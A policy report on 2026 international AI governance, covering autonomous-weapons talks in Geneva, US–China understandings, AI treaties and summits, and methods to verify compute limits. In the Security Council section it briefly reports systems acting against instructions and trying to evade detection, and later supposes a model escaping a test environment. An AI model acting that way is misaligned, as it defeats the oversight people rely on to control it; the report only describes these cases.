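Some press reports said negotiators had also removed a human check on targets chosen by AI. Panama and Cuba described the loss in more general terms. The final text still requires control and human judgment, but the Italian delegate noted that a person may exercise them "directly or indirectly". On a loose reading, a commander who chooses an area and a type of target in advance exercises indirect control without seeing the individual targets. Negotiators also seem to have dropped the qualifier "context-appropriate", which three military powers had opposed, because delegates who praised the final wording spoke only of "control and human judgment".

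Austria's delegate said, without naming them, that "a few delegations" had brought in last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to UDN's *規範「殺手機器人」 128國達共識*, a Taiwanese report on the September agreement. The American delegate said instead that the group had run out of time on some subjects.

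The cuts left the parties without an agreed statement of how the existing legal ban on weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians applies to software. Such a statement would have made it harder for a government to defend an unpredictable weapon with its own interpretation of the ban. The cuts did not change the law itself, and Panama insisted that nobody could read the new text as weakening the ban.

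### The review conference of November 2026

The September report left the next step to the review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding instrument. Campaigners wanted the negotiations to take one year.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, a slim majority of its 128 parties. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol, and Panama had suggested looking at this route. But the conference must adopt any protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted without a vote. A majority could therefore start formal negotiations over a great power's objection but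 would probably struggle to get a protocol adopted.

Russia objected to observers on the first day, and the conference moved into informal sessions. In September, Russia had agreed to the rules for the preparatory meeting only on condition that observers kept to their specialities and accused no party of anything. Otherwise, its delegate said, the decision on the rules would be "null and void", according to the transcript of the opening day in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). On the Thursday, Russia asked for changes to the draft report, including some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

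The news aggregator Head Topics, in *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, reported that the United States wanted any negotiations to last five years and that France was trying to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules. The headline was premature, because the delegates continued through Friday night and reached agreement after four in the morning on 21 November.

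Countries at the Geneva conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The Times of Israel, *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*). The work is meant to settle which autonomous weapons the law already forbids and which governments could allow under regulation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

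The experts in Geneva have been told to "elaborate" an instrument, which could be a code of conduct rather than a treaty. The UN General Assembly used the same word in 2019 when, on a Russian proposal, it set up a committee on cybercrime. That committee produced a binding treaty, but it had been told from the start to write a convention. The timetable for the Geneva talks is much closer to the one year that campaigners wanted than to the five that the United States wanted. On legal force, the United States and Russia gave up nothing, and either can still block the result in 2028.

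### Who opposed binding rules?

News reports disagree about which governments were responsible for the deadlock. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel. Other accounts added Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The conference's draft final report identifies no government as responsible, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Governments' statements to each other in September are more useful evidence.

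| Government | Position on the next mandate, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | No convincing case for new limits; the expert group should remain a forum for discussion |
| United States | Several more years of detailed work, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| China | New rules inside the convention, under a mandate that every party accepts |
| India | More time to deliberate, and no stigma for the technology |
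| Britain | A mandate with broad support; no request for negotiations |
| Japan and South Korea | More talks in a forum that includes the major military states |
| Germany | A mandate to advance work on "a meaningful instrument" |
| France | Could accept a mandate to negotiate, but would settle for one that wins consensus |

Russia was the only one of these to reject new restrictions outright, and its foreign ministry again called them premature in November. The United States accepted an instrument but wanted it to be non-binding. Russia, India and Turkey backed the American preference in September, according to Reuters, as cited by UDN. Israel also belongs with this group because it objected to the wording on human control.

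Britain, Japan and South Korea did not ask for a treaty, and Britain had argued for years that existing law was enough. It is fair to count them among the states that were not pushing for binding rules, although none of them publicly threatened to block a treaty. Listing France and Germany as opponents is misleading. Both are among the 44 states behind a joint paper, CCW (2025), and the core of that group had already declared the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations". In November the European Union asked for an ambitious negotiating mandate but left the legal form open, which may be why France and Germany were listed as opponents.

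Singapore gave the best argument for patience. Its delegate said that many governments regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that a treaty without the states most able to build autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. Austria had already said that another round of discussion would not settle anything the experts had failed to settle in their last week. Both could be right. If the great powers will not sign a strict treaty and more talks will not change their minds, other governments must choose between a weak text that includes the great powers and a strong one that does not.

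### Votes and declarations outside Geneva

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so governments that want binding rules have raised autonomous weapons there every year since 2023. The 2023 and 2024 figures are from the full Assembly, and the 2025 figures are from its disarmament committee, which votes first.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
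| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Arranged consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Urged parties to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation" |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). India voted no in 2023. China abstained in 2023 and 2025. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third.

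Between the American votes, President Trump replaced President Biden, and the resolution moved from collecting opinions to mentioning negotiations. The change in the resolution was slight, and Britain, France and Germany accepted it. The change of president therefore probably mattered more, though the Biden administration had not wanted a binding treaty either. Voting against such a resolution blocks nothing, but it causes a government some embarrassment and shows the others what to expect in Geneva.

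Since 2023, governments have also met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. These cover all military uses of AI, not only weapons, and produce voluntary declarations. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first declaration in The Hague in February 2023. The organisers had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

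In 2023 the United States wrote its own declaration, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its signatories promise to follow the laws of war, test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states, most of them American allies and partners, had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version, in February 2023, also said that humans should stay in control of every action critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. By November, when other governments began to sign, the United States had weakened its own text by removing that sentence.

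Since 2023, the United States has withdrawn support from non-binding texts, so the dispute over the Geneva instrument is probably about more than its legal force. A government that sees AI as a race may dislike even a voluntary standard, because its own officers, courts and allies could hold it to the standard while its rivals ignored it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed on military AI

Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the last two days of the Geneva conference. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

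Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he narrowed this to "major military actions", and later to a rule that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single vehicle to hit, while the last would cover little beyond starting a war or a large offensive, decisions that no government is known to have handed to a machine.

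He did not say what makes an operation major or what a human has to do to be involved. A general who orders an offensive has launched it, even if thousands of drones then pick their own targets for a month. On this reading, both armed forces could use every autonomous weapon they are developing and still keep the promise. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and would not affect the contest for AI supremacy.

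The minister mentioned unspecified safeguards but no inspections, data exchange or complaints procedure. Verification would be difficult in any case, because the same drone may attack with or without an operator's approval depending on a software setting, and the two governments are unlikely to show each other their code. The minister's account is also weak evidence of what the other side believes it has promised, especially because it changed during the interview.

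The nearest precedent is the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the understanding reached in Shenzhen, it had no means of verification, but its subject was clear because people generally know what a nuclear weapon is and roughly who may order its use. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader and much less specific. It may still be useful if it leads officials from both countries to discuss definitions, or if it gives a Chinese or American officer a reason to object to a plan that leaves out human control.

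Bessent's remarks did not change the American position in Geneva, where the conference ended about a day later. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as reporting that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement there.

### Does military stake predict a government's position?

Much of the record fits a simple theory that governments oppose limits on the weapons they expect to use. Russia, the United States, Israel, India and Turkey all build armed drones or missiles that search for their own targets, and all have resisted binding rules. None of the seven states that proposed negotiations in November is a great power or a leading maker of such weapons.

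The parties' one clear success in banning a weapon early also fits this pattern, because the ban took away little that the great powers wanted. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people, before any army had come to depend on them. The United States had just given up its own plans for such a weapon, and every army could keep the lasers it used for measuring distance and guiding bombs.

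France and Germany fit the theory less well, because both have large arms industries and both accepted negotiations. Pakistan has armed drones and a much stronger rival, yet it has called for a ban since 2013 and is among the 44 states behind the joint paper. Perhaps its government expects India to win a race in autonomous weapons and so wants to prevent one. The theory should therefore account for what a government expects to gain relative to its rivals. Even then, it cannot explain the American votes, because the military value of autonomous weapons to the United States did not reverse between 2024 and 2025.

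China is the hardest case for the theory. It is one of the largest makers and exporters of drones, and its armed forces are investing heavily in AI, so the theory predicts it would side with Russia. But China said in 2016 that it supported a binding protocol modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. In September 2026 its delegate still spoke in favour of new rules, though he did not say whether they should be binding.

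China's own definitions partly explain this, because a ban based on them would hardly have restricted it. In a 2018 paper, China said that a lethal autonomous weapon had to be lethal, work without human intervention for its whole mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, and an army could keep almost any other weapon by adding an off switch. In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, defined in much the same way, and "acceptable" ones that governments would regulate.

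The September report is weak evidence against this reading, because China joined a consensus on a description of autonomous weapons much broader than its own. But the description only establishes which weapons the talks cover. The parties have not yet agreed which of those weapons to forbid.

China has asked at every stage for new rules inside the convention and for a mandate acceptable to all, and it abstained when the General Assembly tried to speed up the talks. Because the convention works by consensus, as long as Russia and the United States refuse binding rules, China can support them without expecting to have to obey them, and gain goodwill among the many developing countries that want a treaty. It may also want a treaty that would bind the United States as well as itself. Both motives would lead China to make the same speeches, so they will be hard to tell apart until someone proposes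 a ban that covers a weapon China already sells and that the other great powers are willing to accept.

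## How have great powers acted in the talks on frontier AI?

Governments can choose among several arrangements on frontier AI, so a great power that dislikes one can stay out and sign another. Since 2023 the United States and China have each signed several texts on AI, and each has refused some that the other accepted. Diplomacy on autonomous weapons, by contrast, happens mostly in one forum, where Russia or the United States has to resist a text to weaken it.

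### A treaty that lets states decide about companies

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, began negotiating a convention on AI in 2022. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several other non-members took part. Russia did not, because the Council had expelled it that March over the invasion of Ukraine. China did not take part either.

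The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover private companies, which build nearly all frontier systems. A draft from early 2023 covered AI developed and used by either public bodies or companies, but excluded national defence. The United States wanted the treaty to bind only public authorities and let each state decide whether to extend the duties to companies. According to press reports, Britain, Canada and Israel were among the countries that supported this position. The European Commission resisted because the EU was about to regulate companies through its own AI Act. By December 2023 the negotiators' draft had several alternative versions of the article on scope.

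At the request of the United States, the negotiators had also moved the detailed drafting into a group open only to states that might sign, because American officials did not want outsiders to learn their negotiating positions. Campaigners, including Marc Rotenberg, kept their seats in the full committee. Rotenberg's note in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) describes his part in developing the text.

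Article 3 of the final text, Council of Europe (2024), is a compromise that favours the American position. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", but may do so either by applying the convention's principles or by "other appropriate measures". A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence.

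*Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page from Rotenberg's campaign group CAIDP, describes the treaty as covering the entire life cycle of AI systems. But Article 3 exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and study it internally without the treaty applying to most of that work.

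When they sign or ratify the convention, parties declare whether they will apply its principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database shows three declarations as of October 2026. Norway and the EU will apply the principles, the EU through the AI Act, which it had already passed. Ukraine chose other measures. The United States has made no declaration and can wait until it ratifies.

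No outsider can punish a party that does little to carry out the treaty. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and sets up its own independent oversight. Parties that disagree about what the treaty requires must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification in May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member, so at least four more are needed. Fifteen Council members have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none had ratified by October.

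The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention under Joe Biden on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It has not ratified, and the Trump administration's opposition to international rules makes ratification unlikely. The Europeans probably gave way on how the treaty covers companies because a treaty without the United States would have missed most of the leading developers. The concession weakened the text for every party and gained only a US signature. The governments that banned landmines kept a strict text and went ahead without the United States.

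### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later hosts shifted the focus somewhat each time, from safety to economic opportunity and then to access for developing countries.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed the declaration and joined a plan for governments to test models before release | Signed the declaration, stayed out of the testing plan |
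| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement | Attended, but signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The texts are all voluntary, so refusals to sign are more informative than signatures. China stayed out at Bletchley and Seoul when a smaller group wanted to go beyond general statements of concern. At Bletchley, the United States and its partners planned to let governments test the most advanced models. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries promised to work towards identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless developers reduced them. China may have objected to the thresholds or to the other countries involved, but its government gave little public explanation.

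The United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement three weeks after Trump returned to office. The statement called for open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI, and about 60 countries signed it. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American companies. Britain also declined to sign. Its officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

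Both governments and more than 80 others endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. It dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and its commitments were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The American position had not softened since Paris, but the New Delhi text was easier for Washington to accept than the Paris one.

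The most specific limits on laboratories to come out of the summits were promises by the companies themselves. In Seoul, 16 developers promised to publish their risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included the main American laboratories and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Each company sets its own thresholds, and neither the American nor the Chinese government committed to enforcing the promise.

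### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a few days after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia sent senior officials to sign, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members.

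The agreement's duties are light. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed it article by article, lists functions such as matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, training, aligning standards and supporting open-source development. Addressing AI's risks is one of the organisation's stated purposes, but its work covers only civilian AI, and Magliveras describes no inspections, limits on models, penalties or dispute procedure. Members pay an annual contribution and must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

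China does not have a veto. A Council of all members tries to decide by consensus. If "every effort has been exhausted", it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the membership must be present. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29 signatories. But the quorum would be 20, and if all 20 voted, a decision would need 14 votes.

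| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to carry a decision at that quorum, with no abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

If all 38 members attended and voted, China would need 12 others to block a decision. On paper this is more equal than the UN Security Council, and a majority can decide, unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons. China can accept losing such votes because the organisation has no power over Chinese laboratories. It can also expect to win many of them, since it hosts the secretariat and many members depend on Chinese loans and investment. The organisation may accept money from companies if the Council approves, so Chinese AI firms could help fund it.

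The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. The low threshold makes an early start likely, whereas the Council of Europe's convention has gone more than two years without the five ratifications it needs. Magliveras warns that the organisation could begin work as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

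Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to calls from the Global South (mostly developing countries), according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In November, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that it would focus on practical cooperation and training for those countries, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. Many of these countries lack computing power and expertise, and the United States offers them no comparable body.

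The organisation also suits China's interests. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, compares it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up after Western governments refused to give up their leading positions in the older financial institutions. The United States, every EU member, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India stayed out, and only ten African states had joined by mid-July. Hárs attributes India's absence partly to Pakistan's membership, and interprets the absences overall as either a limit on China's influence or caution about a body whose founding text was not yet public.

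### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it at launch, though press counts differ. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates among the other countries.

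The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

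Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposal is weaker than that comparison suggests. It calls for states to meet when a model crosses a threshold but does not specify what powers they would then have. It also sets no thresholds and binds nobody, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

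None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was among the supporters at launch. Britain and France both favour international rules, so their absence doesn't show opposition. China's absence is harder to interpret, because the country also speaks in favour of international governance but would have had to endorse independent evaluators with access to its companies' models. American officials had rejected this kind of institution since 2025.

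Middle-sized countries seem to see the two initiatives as compatible. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa supported the call two months after signing the Shanghai agreement. A country that builds no frontier models can reasonably want both Chinese training programmes and independent checks on American and Chinese companies, and neither text prevents it from supporting both initiatives.

### The scientific panel and the Security Council

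The United States and China cooperated on AI at the UN in 2024 by co-sponsoring each other's General Assembly resolutions. The American resolution, adopted in March, was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, adopted in July, was about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Neither resolution restricted companies or governments.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence on the opportunities and risks of civilian AI and cannot tell governments what to do. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although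 two of its members are American.

The American vote could not stop the panel, which published its first thematic brief in September. The United States had let the panel's terms of reference pass six months before the vote, under the same president, so the vote looks like a protest against the UN taking any role in AI governance. A government that wanted only to avoid binding rules would have had little to fear from a panel that writes reports.

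France, which held the Security Council presidency in September, called a high-level meeting on AI for the 23rd. The scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Council that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for a common way to define and report AI incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and also proposed systems for states to verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

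Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", as Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) reported. Trump had begun using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so Kratsios was not referring only to hypothetical future systems. Kratsios argued that rapid advances are no reason to pause or to create new global bodies, because the United States leads the field and has acted to keep its progress safe. He also argued that elected legislators should make the rules for their own citizens, and he encouraged other countries to do the same. He wanted international cooperation to concentrate on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

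The democratic argument has some force, because voters can remove a legislator but not an international official. It is weaker when risks cross borders. If a model built in California helps someone in another country make a pathogen, the people at risk there have no vote in California. In defending national rules, Kratsios also told the Council that the people's representatives "will legislate and regulate", but Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive law on frontier models.

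China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead "in their quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He did not name the United States, but the complaint fits its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Fu objected to technological cliques and to pressure on other countries to choose one side's products, arguing that both would leave the world with incompatible standards.

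Fu's two themes have different consequences for Chinese laboratories, which would gain from looser export controls but not from outside inspection. The accounts of his speech include no proposal for inspection. He wanted technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight, which a national government can provide. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China risks little by taking this position, because it could veto any binding penalty in the Security Council.

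According to Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that humans must control AI, that each state should decide on its own controls, and that international dialogue must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Consensus would let Russia block a text, and an intergovernmental format would keep out the campaigners and experts whom it has tried to restrict in the talks on autonomous weapons. Russia has no laboratory close to the frontier, so it has more influence over the procedure of AI talks than over the technology.

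The American and Chinese speeches differed much more in tone than in substance. All three great powers left company regulation to national governments. The executives asked for more international supervision than Washington was willing to accept. They may be sincere about the danger, but common standards would also bind their competitors, and large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones.

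### A channel for incidents

Trump received Xi at the White House the day after the Security Council meeting. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, with a dialogue to follow in November. The Biden administration had held one round of official talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and announced no second round before it left office.

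An incident channel does not need enforcement the way a limit on models would. Neither government wants to mistake an accident for an attack, so each has a reason to use the channel honestly when a runaway system could be traced to its territory. The United States and the Soviet Union installed their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline remained in place through decades of hostility, and both sides used it during the 1967 Middle East war.

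China has withheld communication with the American military during crises. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China held that the United States should stop the behaviour that caused the crisis. An AI channel could fail in the same way when the two governments needed it.

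The incentive to report also depends on the incident. A government might get help by reporting a system that is already spreading across borders, but if it reported that a model had escaped from a test environment and been recaptured, it would reveal something about the model's abilities and the laboratory's weaknesses to a rival. Governments are wary of inspectors for the same reason. A channel can pass on only what the laboratories have told their own government, and the two sides would need a shared definition of a reportable incident, which Bengio was still asking for in September.

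### What would limit their own laboratories?

By early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had accepted an international duty that would stop one of its laboratories from training or releasing a model. The closest the United States has come is signing the Council of Europe's convention, but it has not ratified the convention and could meet its terms on companies with measures of its own choosing. China has ratified the Shanghai agreement, but its duties under that agreement are to the organisation. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November concerns the use of force and does not cover commercial development.

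The American and Chinese governments both limit their own laboratories. Since August 2023 China has required companies to register many public generative AI services and pass a security assessment, though the rules exempt research that is not offered to the Chinese public. The American government's intervention in June 2026 took two leading models offline. Both governments therefore object to limits that a foreign government could interpret or enforce, rather than to all limits.

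American AI companies have accepted some foreign supervision that their government did not negotiate. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to European regulators. The signatories wanted an easier way to show they comply with the AI Act, but Meta refused to sign. Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies, so the arrangement depends partly on how far the EU can resist him.

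The two governments' positions also fit Fearon's definition of power as suffering less without an agreement. A government that believes it leads, as Kratsios said the United States does, sees shared control mainly as a way for others to slow it down. China says it wants rules, and the rules it describes most precisely would give it and its partners more access to technology. This explanation predicts that the two governments would begin to adopt each other's arguments if China overtook the United States. The explanation would be wrong if Washington kept rejecting global institutions after losing its lead. That is possible, because the Trump administration has also opposed international bodies on subjects where it is not in a race.

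The arrangement each government prefers also gives it little reason to accept stricter limits. Laws passed by Congress do not bind Chinese companies, so a strict law would restrict American laboratories but not their main rivals. Likewise, without the United States as a member, any binding limit the Shanghai organisation set on frontier models would restrict Chinese laboratories but not the leading American ones.

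## Can an AI agreement be designed so that one state cannot block enforcement?

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every AI training run above a certain size before it begins, and to let a joint secretariat monitor it. Neither side promises to stop training, but each gets warning of what the other is building. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses this case to study how lessons from arms control apply to AI. The case is also a good test of enforcement, because two governments that cannot enforce a duty to report are unlikely to enforce a limit.

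A government that broke an AI agreement could stall enforcement at every step, and researchers have proposed ways around most of these obstacles. But a state that would veto enforcement can also refuse to sign a treaty that gives it no veto, so a design is useful only if a great power would sign it.

### Finding an undeclared run

How easily others could find a secret run depends on the size at which runs must be declared. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to perform 10^26 or 10^24 arithmetic operations, assuming the chips run at half their top speed. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The site descriptions come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

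| H100s | How visible the site is | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find its cooling plant | 8 months | 2 days |
| 1,000 | Has the same cooling equipment as a hotel or hospital | 6 years | 23 days |
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 64 years | 8 months |

If the threshold is 10^26, a cheater would need about 6,400 chips to finish within a year, which is close to the size satellites can find, but if it is 10^24, a single container would be enough. These detection limits are also unreliable against a government that is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. About a million of the 20 million AI chips produced so far may have no known owner.

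The secretariat would therefore combine several methods, each of which could also reveal something the inspected state wants to keep secret.

| Method | Sign of an undeclared run | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Factory and sales records show more chips than the government declared | How fast the state could expand its computing power |
| Power readings | A site that reported idle chips draws a full load | The rhythm of a laboratory's experiments |
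| Site visits | Inspectors find extra chips, or chips wired together for training | Military or commercial work in the same building |
| Devices in or beside the chips | Activity logs or data traffic do not match the declared work | Code, data or the model itself, if someone tampers with the device |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could evade the first three until engineers solve several open problems. The three that rely on people could start sooner, though whistleblowing is much riskier in some countries than in others.

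Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. The software that spots a hidden run can also extract secrets from harmless data, so the inspected state offers less data. That leaves more doubt, and its rival then demands more access. Daley proposes building devices that report only whether the state complied, and letting the inspected state check what the devices collected. Researchers have shown that this works in six limited tasks, but not against a government determined to spy.

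A government could also stall by arguing about how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Daley suggests that both sides test the equipment together before their positions harden. Seismologists did this for the later test-ban treaty, but the work took two decades.

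Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts that the men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper advises inspectors to check that the machines work. It also proposes timing the signals between a chip and trusted servers, since a chip that responds too slowly cannot be where its owner says it is. A state could stage a better deception than three men, so inspectors would need several kinds of evidence from the same site.

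### Who makes the accusation?

Most research on verifying AI agreements covers how to detect violations but not how to respond to them, even though a government has to be willing to act on what it finds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly excludes enforcement, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss the response either.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that removing the veto is not enough to ensure enforcement. Any member may demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so no great power can block it alone. Yet no member has ever requested one. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources, may face a demand for an inspection in return, and will have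 helped the accused if inspectors find nothing.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal published at Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. They propose a monitoring network that would collect power-grid records, chip export data, patterns in cloud computing use and information volunteered by companies. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

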